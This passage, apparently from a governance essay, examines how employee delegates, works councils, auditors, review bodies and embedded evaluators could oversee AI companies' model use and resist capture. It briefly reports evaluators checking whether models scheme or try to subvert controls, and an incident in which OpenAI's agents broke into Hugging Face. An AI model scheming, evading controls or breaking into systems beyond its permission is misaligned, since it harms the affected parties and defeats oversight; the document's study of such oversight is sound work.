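An ombudsperson is the easiest of the three to approach. Under the association's standards, ombudspersons are outside the management line, hold no other post that could create a conflict of interest and decide for themselves whether to pursue a concern. They keep a visitor's identity secret unless they see an imminent risk of serious harm. But they do not carry out formal investigations or make binding decisions, and telling them about a problem doesn't count as officially notifying the organisation.

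Under that last rule, an employee at an AI company might tell the ombudsperson about a suspicious run and assume that the company now had to act, even though it might not have been legally notified. A company that wanted an ombudsperson to search its usage logs and issue findings would have to depart from the standards and create something closer to an inspector general, who investigates a US government department from within. Some employees would probably be slower to confide in an investigator.

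A safety council can have much stronger powers, including a veto, but the leaders who grant them can usually withdraw them. Elected representatives do not owe their seats to management. They may know less about AI than an appointed expert, although this is a smaller drawback at a company full of AI researchers. Elections also don't stop managers from doing favours for representatives once they are in office. At Volkswagen, managers corrupted leading members of the works council.

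### How German law informs a works council

Germany has had elected works councils for about a century, and the law that governs them, the Works Constitution Act, sets up something close to delegated access. Employees can elect a council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Members serve four-year terms, and a workplace of 1,200 people has 15 members. The Act sets out what members may learn and what they may pass on.

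1. Section 80 lists the council's general tasks, which include checking that the employer obeys the laws, safety rules and agreements that protect employees. The employer must give the council the information it needs for these tasks, fully and in good time, and must hand over the necessary documents on request.
2. The council can call in an outside expert after agreeing the terms with the employer. Since 2021 the law has taken it for granted that a council needs one when it has to assess the introduction or use of AI.
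3. Section 106 requires a company with more than 100 permanent employees to have an economic committee as well. The works council appoints its three to seven members. The company must tell them about its finances, production, investment plans and new working methods, and about anything else that could substantially affect employees' interests. It may hold back whatever would endanger its trade or business secrets.
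4. If the two sides cannot agree on what the company owes the committee, a conciliation board with an impartial chair decides.
5. Section 79 forbids members of either body to disclose or exploit business secrets that they learned through their office and that the employer expressly marked as confidential. The duty continues after they leave office, and a breach can bring a fine or up to a year in prison. Council members may still discuss the secret among themselves and with the employees' representatives on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the company's managers.

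The employer's stamp makes a document secret only if the contents are a business secret. But most customer contracts would probably qualify, and a council member who read one could not describe it to the colleagues who elected her.

The Act also gives these rights so that a works council can protect employees, and nothing in section 80 obviously entitles the council to learn how an army uses a model. The economic committee has a better claim to know at least that a large military contract exists and what it means for the business. But the company could claim that the details are secret, and neither body has a clear right to read a customer's usage log.

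The council's position is much stronger over the log of internal uses. Section 87 requires the employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A log of who ran which model, and why, fits that description. The council, which represents the staff, could make its agreement depend on who may read the log, and it might well object to letting every employee inspect every colleague's work.

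None of the leading American AI companies falls under this law at its headquarters, but they could adopt its terms by contract. The most important term when leaders want to hide something is that an outsider settles disputes over what the company must disclose.

### What representation has changed in practice

Economists have measured how employee representation affects companies, and the effects are mostly small. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, used a German reform of August 1994. Until then, stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 staff but kept the rule for existing ones. The economists compared corporations founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after, and used limited-liability companies, whose rules did not change,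 as a further check.

Employee seats had no detectable effect on wages, the gaps between high and low earners, or labour's share of income. They also did not deter investment, which was, if anything, higher where employees had seats.

The results were similar in Finland, which in 1991 introduced employee representation on the boards of companies with at least 150 staff. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021), in *Voice at Work*, compared how companies on either side of that threshold changed afterwards. Employees with representatives were no less likely to quit, and their job quality improved slightly at most. Productivity and the companies' chances of survival rose a little. Interviews and surveys suggested that representation mainly helped employers and employees share information and gave employees little extra power.

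*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed the wider research and added comparisons of countries that changed their laws between the 1960s and the 2010s. It found effects ranging from none to small improvements for companies and workers. The reviewers suggest that the laws give employees little real authority, and that informal consultation was already common in many of the countries that passed them.

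These findings don't support the fear that employees' representatives will cripple a business, but they also give little reason to think that representatives with a minority of the votes will change leaders' decisions. None of the studies measured whether representatives uncovered misconduct, which is the main purpose of delegated access at an AI company. The Finnish evidence on shared information is encouraging on that point, but the leaders in those companies were presumably willing to share it. If a chief executive had something to hide, a delegate would need an enforceable right to the records and somebody outside the company to take them to.

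### Proposals for appointed specialists

Two detailed proposals for AI companies rely on appointed specialists. The first, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), is a primer from Apollo Research that proposes two bodies for models a company uses internally. An Internal Deployment Team would monitor use, through technical means and human review, and enforce the company's rules on it. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise deployment decisions. One of the two dangers these bodies are meant to prevent is that someone accumulates power undetected and uses it to disrupt democracy.

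The rules would sort employees into tiers and limit the most advanced models to people who need them and, perhaps, have security clearance. This would make theft and casual misuse harder. But exclusive access to the best models is the first route to power in Forethought's account, so the plan depends heavily on whether the team may examine what the top tier does.

Stix and colleagues also propose that companies tell "cleared internal staff" and relevant government agencies about a model's capabilities, test results and safety measures before internal use begins. These staff would learn that a dangerous model was about to run inside the company. The proposed disclosures don't include who would use the model or for what, so the team and the board would still have to watch for an improper purpose.

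The other proposal is to use internal auditors, as banks and listed companies already do. Internal auditors work inside a company but report directly to its board, and under professional standards they should have unrestricted access to the records they need. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could work when some of the records are themselves dangerous.

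The paper divides the information into four types. Structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, shows who is supposed to be in charge and carries little risk. Procedural information describes how staff are supposed to put the policies into practice. Operational information, from interviews and incident records, shows what they actually do. The paper cites Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of operations found that people systematically failed to follow written procedures. Technical information, which includes system logs, test results and the models' weights, is the most sensitive type.

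Grouping logs with weights may suit an auditor testing a company's cyber defences. It is too cautious for information on model uses, because a thief could do much less harm with that information than with weights. A company that followed the four types literally might keep delegates from seeing the records they most need.

Gomez and colleagues reject a simple choice between granting and refusing access, and describe several arrangements in between:

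- The company can use tiers, with the most sensitive items open to very few people or even to the chief audit executive alone. Outside specialists then work from answers that the internal auditors have validated.
- Auditors can inspect material in a "clean room", a controlled setting that keeps the material from leaving.
- The company can limit how long a session lasts and how much an auditor may retrieve, and can monitor the session throughout.

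OpenAI has already given Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models to look for signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk using written answers, interviews and a checklist, without directly inspecting most of the sensitive evidence. Delegates could read usage logs under similar conditions, provided the executives whose runs they were examining did not control the session.

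Auditors also have a rule that if a company denies them technical access, they should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their findings. A delegate could follow the same rule by reporting that she had found no misuse in the internal log but had not seen the log for classified customers, so that colleagues would know how much her reassurance covered.

Audits are slow, however. High-risk areas usually get one a year, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, while the paper puts the gap between major model releases at about 110 days. An insider power grab could be over before the auditors finished their report. Auditors would be more useful for checking that the log is complete, by starting a run without warning and seeing whether it appears there.

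People may also suspect that employees will not audit their own company impartially. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside experts for particular jobs. They would also require a cooling-off period before staff who helped design a control could audit it.

### Committees of directors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the best-known body of this kind at an AI company, has no ordinary employees on it. OpenAI's board set it up in May 2024 with four directors (including the chief executive, Sam Altman) and five senior employees (including the chief scientist and the head of security). That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

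The change removed OpenAI's chief executive from a committee that was supposed to check his decisions. It also removed everyone else who worked in the company day to day. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before a major release, and it can delay the release until it is satisfied. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced terms that kept the committee under the non-profit foundation that controls the company and confirmed the committee's power to halt a release.

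Few delegates have had a stronger formal power over a product than the committee has, but that power applies when a model is released. The committee has much less control over a model that the company keeps for internal use, or over what a customer does with one already on the market. Part-time directors are also unlikely to read usage logs themselves, and will depend on what managers choose to include in the briefing.

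More companies may soon have a committee like this. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Board committees are made up of directors, so an ordinary employee could join only by first becoming a director. A company could therefore satisfy the accord without letting any of its staff see more of how its models are used than they do now.

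### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in Britain began campaigning for representation in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition jointly with another union, Unite. Nobody had yet balloted the staff as a whole.

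The workers asked Google to restore the promise, to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds and to create an independent ethics oversight body. One researcher told Nolan that staff could regain their leverage if they won a seat in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, or even on Alphabet's board. A seat in the deployment reviews would amount to delegated access if it came with the documents.

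CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that Google turned down voluntary union recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that British rules then allowed 20 working days for the talks, extendable by agreement. The talks did not produce an agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot.

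About 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. The CWU's John Chadfield complained that managers had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and had acted in good faith throughout. Google had meanwhile agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a change in the law, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

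The vote had still not taken place on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, put the number of staff at 1,200. Such applications can be slow and can fail. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent the staff of a single Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to recognition.

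Winning the ballot would not by itself give the staff a say over military contracts. When Google refused voluntary recognition, it described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The unions used almost the same words in Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. According to Steinhorn, who clearly sympathises with the staff, management now argues that employees may not negotiate over contracts and technologies at all.

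The law allows a wider deal if Google agrees to one. As Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) explains, unions can obtain recognition by legal order only for "certain limited purposes", but a voluntary agreement may also cover the allocation of work, which could include a right to refuse a project. But most such agreements bind the parties "in honour only", so if Google broke one, the union's last resort would be a strike.

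The representatives' right to information would be narrow too. British law entitles a recognised union to the information it needs for bargaining, but only on the subjects for which the employer recognises it. The employer may also withhold anything it received in confidence or whose disclosure would harm national security. A classified contract with the Pentagon falls outside the right for all three reasons. Elected representatives at DeepMind would therefore start with weaker rights to the company's records than a German works council has. Google would have to consent to any ethics body that could read such contracts.

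The staff have some bargaining power with Google. They told Steinhorn that DeepMind would find them hard to replace, and that they wanted to organise before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. One of them had heard that some Anthropic employees were also starting to support organising, partly because they were concerned about forms of corporate governance that would centralise power.

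## Designs that combine delegates with reports to all staff

Before Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon, Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, drafted a framework under which a body of seven senior employees would read the company's government AI contracts in full. Other AI staff would not see the contracts, but they would learn from a yearly report how often the leadership had gone ahead despite an adverse finding. Anyone assigned to a government project could also ask whether the leadership had done so for that project. Turner wrote the framework in his own time and had experts in military and surveillance law review it, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

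Adding reports to all staff addresses a weakness of delegated access. Leaders can ignore a committee, and if its findings are confidential, nobody else will know. With the reports, staff can learn that leaders overrode an objection to a contract without reading the contract itself.

### Who sits on the body and what it checks

Turner's Defense AI Review Body would judge contracts against two standards. The targeting standard forbids using the company's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. The profiling standard forbids using it on bulk data to produce profiles or risk scores of people who have not been individually identified as subjects of an investigation. Both apply to armed forces, intelligence agencies, police and immigration authorities, in the United States and abroad.

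The company's chief scientist would appoint all seven members after consulting other executives. At least four would come from AI research or development and two from teams that work on defence or public-sector contracts. The remaining seat would go to someone from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer who specialises in armed conflict. Members would serve staggered two-year terms and spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews. Together they would do the work of about one and a half full-time people. At least four full-time staff would support them.

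Only two or three members would hold top-secret clearance. Turner wanted an uncleared majority so that classification rules could not bind the whole body. The cleared members would read the secret details and give the others an unclassified summary. If the others doubted the summary, they could vote to send in a second cleared reviewer, possibly from outside the company.

The framework treats these summaries as the company's own opinions, which the government has no authority to classify. The Pentagon might well disagree, and a cleared member who revealed too much could face prosecution. Turner's draft gives members outside lawyers for such disputes and suspends their duty to report if those lawyers confirm a credible legal risk. The full body might therefore have to judge the most secret contracts on very little information.

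The framework also covers customers whose model use leaves no log the company can read. It would require targeting and surveillance work to run on the company's cloud, or on customers' machines that stayed connected to it, so that the company could monitor and suspend the work. Customers with isolated networks would get only narrow models, for tasks such as translation or maintenance, under 12-month licences.

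### One contract, from submission to override

Suppose a border agency wants to use the company's model to give millions of travellers a risk score, based on phone-location records bought from data brokers.

1. The sales team submits the contract. A member from AI research judges that it may breach the profiling standard, so the body must review it before the company signs. A translation contract could go ahead at once, and the body would have 15 business days afterwards to look at it.
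2. The body confirms that the file is complete and then has ten business days to reach a finding. It can give itself up to ten more by issuing a written hold. If it misses the deadline, the company may sign.
3. The body finds the contract non-compliant. Its written finding must list the documents it read and the criteria it applied, and it has two business days to inform the chief scientist.
4. The chief scientist has another two business days to go ahead or refer the matter to the chief executive. Nobody else in the company can authorise an override. The chief scientist decides to go ahead and, before the company signs, must write an explanation that answers the specific finding. For a contract already in force, the explanation is due within 30 days.
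5. The body considers the explanation and maintains its finding by majority vote. If at least six of the seven members agree, it sends the papers to a committee of the company's board, which may do nothing. Five votes are enough for a breach of the targeting standard.
6. An engineer assigned to the project asks the body's staff about its status. Within ten business days she learns that the contract breaches the profiling standard and that the chief scientist overrode the finding.

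The review and the chief scientist's decision can take up to 24 business days after the file is complete. The table shows what each party learns.

| Party | What it learns about the border contract | When |
|---|---|---|
| Review body and its staff | The full terms, the planned use and the leadership's explanation | During the review |
| Chief scientist | The finding and the reasons for it | Within two business days of the finding |
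| Board committee | The finding, the explanation and the body's reply, if six members vote to send them | Within ten business days |
| Engineer on the project | Which standard the contract breaches, and whether the chief scientist or the chief executive overrode the finding | Within ten business days of asking |
| Other AI employees | That the yearly total includes one more override, and the rank of whoever decided it | Up to a year later |
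| Employees outside the AI units | Nothing | – |

### The six answers

The engineer could have received any of six answers about her project:

- It is compliant.
- It needs modification, and the changes are pending, in progress or overdue.
- It is non-compliant and the leadership has overridden the finding.
- It is under review, with an expected completion date.
- Nobody has reviewed it yet. If either standard might apply, her question starts a review.
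- It is outside the framework's scope.

An employee who learns of an override can leave the project. The company may not require her to work on it as a condition of employment or penalize her for requesting reassignment. The body's staff do not tell her managers that she asked about the override, although the managers would probably guess if she requested a transfer soon afterwards.

This right gives an advisory finding some force, because a chief scientist who overrides the body risks losing the engineers who would carry out the contract, at least while the company still needs engineers for the work. Everyone on the project can ask the same question, and the framework doesn't forbid them to compare answers, so they could find out that they all know about the override and refuse together. Opening the usage log to all staff would offer the same advantage, but here nobody has to show them the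 contract.

Employees who are not assigned to the project cannot ask about it. This excludes an engineer who improves the general model that the border system runs on, and it would probably have excluded Sofia Liguori, who worked on electrical grids. A company could instead let any AI employee ask about any contract, but it would then have to reveal which contracts exist.

### What the yearly report leaves out

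The yearly report would give AI staff the number of contracts reviewed, the number of findings of each kind and what happened to the adverse ones. It would also include how often someone had restricted the body's access and how often secrecy had kept the full body from making its own assessment. Like an auditor's "limited assurance", these figures would show readers how much the body could not check.

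The override count does not show how serious each case was. The body would count its findings separately for each agency that used a system, which stops a company from hiding many uses inside one large contract. But if 12 police forces used a tool with a minor defect, the leadership could add 12 overrides to the count, while the border agency's scoring of millions of travellers would add only one. The report could state which standard each override breached, since project staff can already learn this by asking, and the body could grade each breach for severity.

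A count of zero is also ambiguous, because it might mean that leaders always followed the body's advice or that the body had stopped issuing adverse findings. An override made just after one report would not appear until the next, by which time the system might have been running for most of a year.

### Making abolition conspicuous

Turner wanted to stop Google from weakening the body as quietly as it had weakened its 2018 AI principles. Google could change or dissolve the body only after giving all AI employees 30 days' notice and a reason. If it dissolved the body while adverse findings were outstanding, it would have to disclose those findings and the current year's report to the same employees, which is more than it would have to reveal if it left the body in place.

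The same notice applies to less direct methods, such as cutting the body's budget, leaving seats vacant for more than 30 days, restricting its access or moving AI work to a unit outside its remit. The body can also declare by majority vote that someone has materially impaired its work. If the company doesn't fix the problem within 15 days, the body must tell all AI employees within the next 24 hours. A member who resigns over the handling of a finding may tell those employees so without anyone's approval.

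The leadership could still give notice, wait 30 days and abolish the body, but staff could use that time to organise, and they would know what the leadership had ignored. Google's employees had far less time in April 2026, when the company signed its Pentagon deal within hours of receiving their letter.

### What the chief scientist and the lawyers control

The chief scientist appoints the members, can remove them and may override their findings. A chief scientist who chose four compliant members would control every vote. The chief scientist must explain a removal in writing, but only to the other members. The framework gives members who resign the right to address staff but doesn't extend it to those who are dismissed, so a member who expected dismissal would do better to resign first.

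Turner did try to protect the body from the chief executive. If the chief scientist leaves or loses the job, the body's chair takes over the chief scientist's powers under the framework, including the power to appoint members. The chief executive therefore could not take control of the body just by replacing the chief scientist with a friendlier one.

The voting rules can prevent a finding from reaching the board. A finding under the profiling standard needs six votes, so at least one member from the public-sector teams has to support it. But those members must stand aside from contracts that their own team or management line negotiated. If both public-sector members had to stand aside from the border contract, only five members could vote, too few to send a finding to the board.

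A company lawyer would attend all the body's deliberations, without a vote, so that the company could claim attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure in court. Turner argues that this would give the company a record of its care that it could show to a judge but an opponent could not demand. Courts may reject the claim, because American judges usually ask whether legal advice was a main purpose of a discussion, and a lawyer's presence doesn't prove that it was. A company that relies on some privileged papers may also have to hand over others on the same subject.

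Privilege would also restrict what employees can learn. It belongs to the company and only the general counsel can waive it, so members could not circulate a finding that the leadership had ignored. A general counsel might argue that disclosing the outstanding findings when the body was dissolved would destroy the privilege. The framework does not settle whether privilege or disclosure would take precedence.

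The body has more power than its advisory status suggests. The company needs the body's approval to remove or alter the monitoring that detects breaches. The body also decides what counts as a complete file, and its deadline doesn't start until it has one. If membership falls below four, sensitive new contracts must wait until the chief scientist fills the seats. Any two members, even if they are in the minority, can force a review of an active contract at any time.

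The framework applies to government customers, so none of these powers covers the company's own use of its models. The body would have no reason to look at the invented "media strategy" run in the chief executive's office. A company worried about an insider power grab would have to extend the design to the internal usage log and have someone other than a senior executive appoint the members.

### Why Turner conceded so much

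Turner thought that Google's cloud division would push deals through any loophole, that its lawyers were unlikely to tighten his wording and that the Pentagon would not want any terms at all. He therefore gave the cloud division two seats, made its members stand aside only from their own deals, limited the delays and protected the deliberations with privilege. For similar reasons, he kept the findings advisory and relied on disclosure to make them matter.

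He also included some less important provisions that he was prepared to give up in negotiation, among them the route to the board. If Google had accepted the framework without those provisions, disputes could have gone no higher than the chief scientist or the chief executive, and the yearly count would have been the main remaining sanction.

By Turner's account, Google never negotiated. Senior managers insisted that the company would not give in to the Pentagon. Turner appealed to and had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. When nobody responded, Turner messaged the chief executive directly. He writes that nobody evaluated the framework and that Google quietly signed the deal.

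This is one participant's account, and Google might describe the events differently. But Dean, as chief scientist, would have appointed the review body. If Turner is right, Dean sympathised with Anthropic's position and still did not stop the contract, which is a reason not to make the review body depend so heavily on the chief scientist.

Turner also considers the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. It probably would have refused some, because the framework rejects the kind of "all lawful use" standard that Google reportedly accepted and would require access to the legal memos behind the intended uses. Google could still have adopted the framework, overridden an adverse finding and signed the same deal. Its AI staff would then have seen an override in the next yearly report.

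### Outside evaluators with desks in the building

Under Turner's framework, employees whom the chief scientist can remove would compile the override count, and nobody outside the company would check it. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems, could in principle check the count. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment and offer evaluators "employee-level" access.

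Anthropic's reasoning for giving independent evaluators access resembles the case for layered access, with the public in the place of staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see much more than the public does and publish their conclusions. The company compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike the banks, however, Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

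Six employees of the evaluator METR started work under these terms in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and access to systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

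Even METR cannot see customer data or legally privileged information. Without customer data, METR will struggle to see what customers do with Claude. It also could not verify the override count of a body built on Turner's plan, because that body's findings would be privileged. A company that wanted both safeguards would have to make an exception for outsiders.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz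 welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
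| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say | Redactions, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three projects mainly study how models behave and how companies manage the risks. None has the stated task of checking who uses the models and why. Apollo Research will examine internal deployment for signs that a model is pursuing its own aims. If an executive ordered an obedient model to do something improper, there might be no such signs.

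Transluce's agreement does strengthen one group of delegates, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which otherwise depends heavily on managers' briefings. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disagreements over access directly to it. An outside evaluator could also strengthen an employees' council by giving it information that executives had not edited.

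### What staff can tell an outsider

Employees can be an evaluator's best source on what the records leave out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "tell you what you're missing". She complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

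If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such an employee could not report suspicions about an executive to the team in confidence. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo Research also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then learn that the company and its overseers disagreed, but not what about, as with Turner's override count.

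Staff matter even more when outsiders visit only briefly, because the outsiders cannot read everything themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Delegates who asked a model to read a million sessions for them would have the same difficulty.

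Staff may also be afraid to help. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had frightened former colleagues and left them unsure of the rules for working with outside organisations. The letter gives only the researchers' side, and OpenAI may have had other grounds. Even so, employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator are likely to say less.

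Compliance reviews, in which an outside firm checks whether a company follows its own safety policy, are a more routine setting for such conversations. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions. The minimalist version relies on documents alone, a more ambitious one adds interviews with staff, and a comprehensive one also covers technical systems. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management.

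Homewood and colleagues also suggest giving employees a lightly redacted copy of the review under a non-disclosure agreement. Staff would learn far more from this copy, including the reviewer's recommendations, than from Turner's yearly figures. The company would also run less risk than if it published the review. If a company adopted Turner's framework, the reviewer could check whether each override had a written explanation and whether project staff had received accurate answers.

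The company would still decide how much to redact. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that an independent third party must review a risk report on a "highly capable" model if Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. A company could similarly bring in an outside reviewer whenever secrecy kept its delegates from telling staff much, but someone other than the company should decide when a review is needed.

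Employees may censor themselves in interviews too, as Homewood and colleagues acknowledge. How the reviewer selects interviewees can reduce this risk. If managers supply five names and the report mentions an anonymous complaint, they can narrow its source to those five people. If the reviewer picks 60 people at random, and anyone else can ask for an appointment without telling a manager, the complaint is much harder to trace.

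## Can the delegates be captured?

A company's own delegates work for years beside the leaders they oversee, which gives those leaders more time to influence them than they would have with an outside reviewer, who may visit for only a few weeks. Leaders can choose compliant delegates, reward or threaten sitting ones, or control what they see. They can also act without consulting the delegates, or abolish the body. Bypassing or abolishing the body leaves staff as badly protected as capturing it would, even though its members may stay honest.

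Nobody knows how often leaders capture their overseers, because the most successful captures presumably never come to light.

### The price of a delegate's silence

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986) set out what became the classic economic model of an overseer who colludes with the person overseen. The model has an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The owner sees only how much the worker produces, which depends on the worker's effort and on how easy the job is. The supervisor sometimes learns nothing and sometimes obtains proof that the job is easy, which the supervisor can hide but cannot invent. A worker with an easy job can pass it off as a hard one and collect good pay for little effort, and so will pay the supervisor to claim that there was nothing to find.

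The owner can make such a bribe pointless by paying the supervisor at least as much for damaging evidence as the worker could offer for hiding it. The same reasoning applies to a delegate who finds an improper run in the usage log. Let B be the most a leader would pay to keep the run secret, k the share of a bribe that still benefits the delegate after both sides have hidden it, and R what the delegate gains by reporting. The delegate gains more by staying silent if k × B is greater than R.

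Suppose that silence is worth $10 million to a chief executive, that half of any bribe is spent hiding it, and that a delegate gains $1 million by reporting. Each delegate's silence costs the chief executive $2 million. If a committee of seven decides by majority vote whether to report, the chief executive can bribe four members for $8 million and gain $2 million. If any member can report alone, the chief executive has to bribe all seven for $14 million, which is more than their silence is worth. Raising the reward to $1.5 million would make bribery unprofitable under majority vote too, because four members would cost $12 million.

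Threatening a delegate is cheaper for a chief executive than bribing her, because he need not pay her anything. Suppose she owns $3 million in shares that the company can cancel when it dismisses her. A $1 million reward for reporting would not cover that loss. A company would have to protect its delegates' jobs and shares before a reward could have much effect.

In Tirole's model an honest owner pays the reward, but at an AI company the people who set the delegates' pay may be the ones the delegates would report. The reward would then have to come from someone else, such as a foundation that controls the company or a public fund. Rewards this large exist, and the employees who won fraud suits in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study did not depend on their managers for them.

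Large rewards for reports cause trouble when the evidence is ambiguous. The supervisor in Tirole's model cannot invent proof, but a delegate could describe ordinary lobbying as a plot, or threaten to do so unless an executive paid. An outside reviewer should therefore confirm a report before anyone pays a reward for it.

A leader might also pay a delegate to stop looking, before there is anything to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and shows that the owner can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This is another reason to give delegates an easily searchable log.

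It would be hard to reward delegates enough to resist an insider power grab, because B would be enormous and no salary could match a share in running a country. The delegates' best protection may be a low k, because a leader who promises someone a ministry after a coup cannot put that promise in a contract, and a delegate who knows how the leader treats people who get in the way might not believe it.

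### How many delegates a leader needs

Suppose that each of seven delegates has a 20% chance of being under the leader's control, independently of the others, and that every honest delegate sees the misuse and reports it. The leader then controls a majority 3.3% of the time, but all seven only about 0.001% of the time, or once in 78,000. An alarm that any one delegate can raise is therefore far harder to block than one that requires a majority.

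These figures require the members to be independent, and they aren't if one executive picks all seven. The executive could choose only compliant people. The table is based on an assumed 20% chance of this, and otherwise everyone the executive picks is honest. Each independent member still has a separate 20% chance of being captured.

| Who picks the seven delegates | Leader controls a majority | Leader controls all seven |
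|---|---|---|
| Seven independent sources | 3.3% | 0.001% |
| One executive picks all seven | 20% | 20% |
| The executive picks six, and one is independent | 20% | 4% |
| The executive picks four, and three are independent | 20% | 0.16% |

If any member can raise an alarm, a single independent member reduces the risk from 20% to 4%. If raising an alarm takes a majority, that member makes no difference, because the executive's six members can outvote her. Staff who can win only one or two seats should therefore ask for the right to raise an alarm before asking for more seats.

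Seven delegates who can each raise an alarm will also raise more mistaken ones. If each has a 5% chance of raising one by mistake in a given year, there will be at least one mistaken alarm in about 30% of years. Requiring two delegates to agree, as Turner did for reviews of active contracts, would reduce this to about 4%. But if the executive had picked six of the seven, the only independent delegate would need one of those six to agree before acting. A better way to limit the damage from mistakes is to have the alarm trigger something modest, such as an outside review, so that no single delegate can halt the business.

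### Choosing the delegates: Siemens

Management can choose delegates most easily when it has the formal power to appoint them. But Siemens, the German engineering group, influenced who sat on bodies that employees elected.

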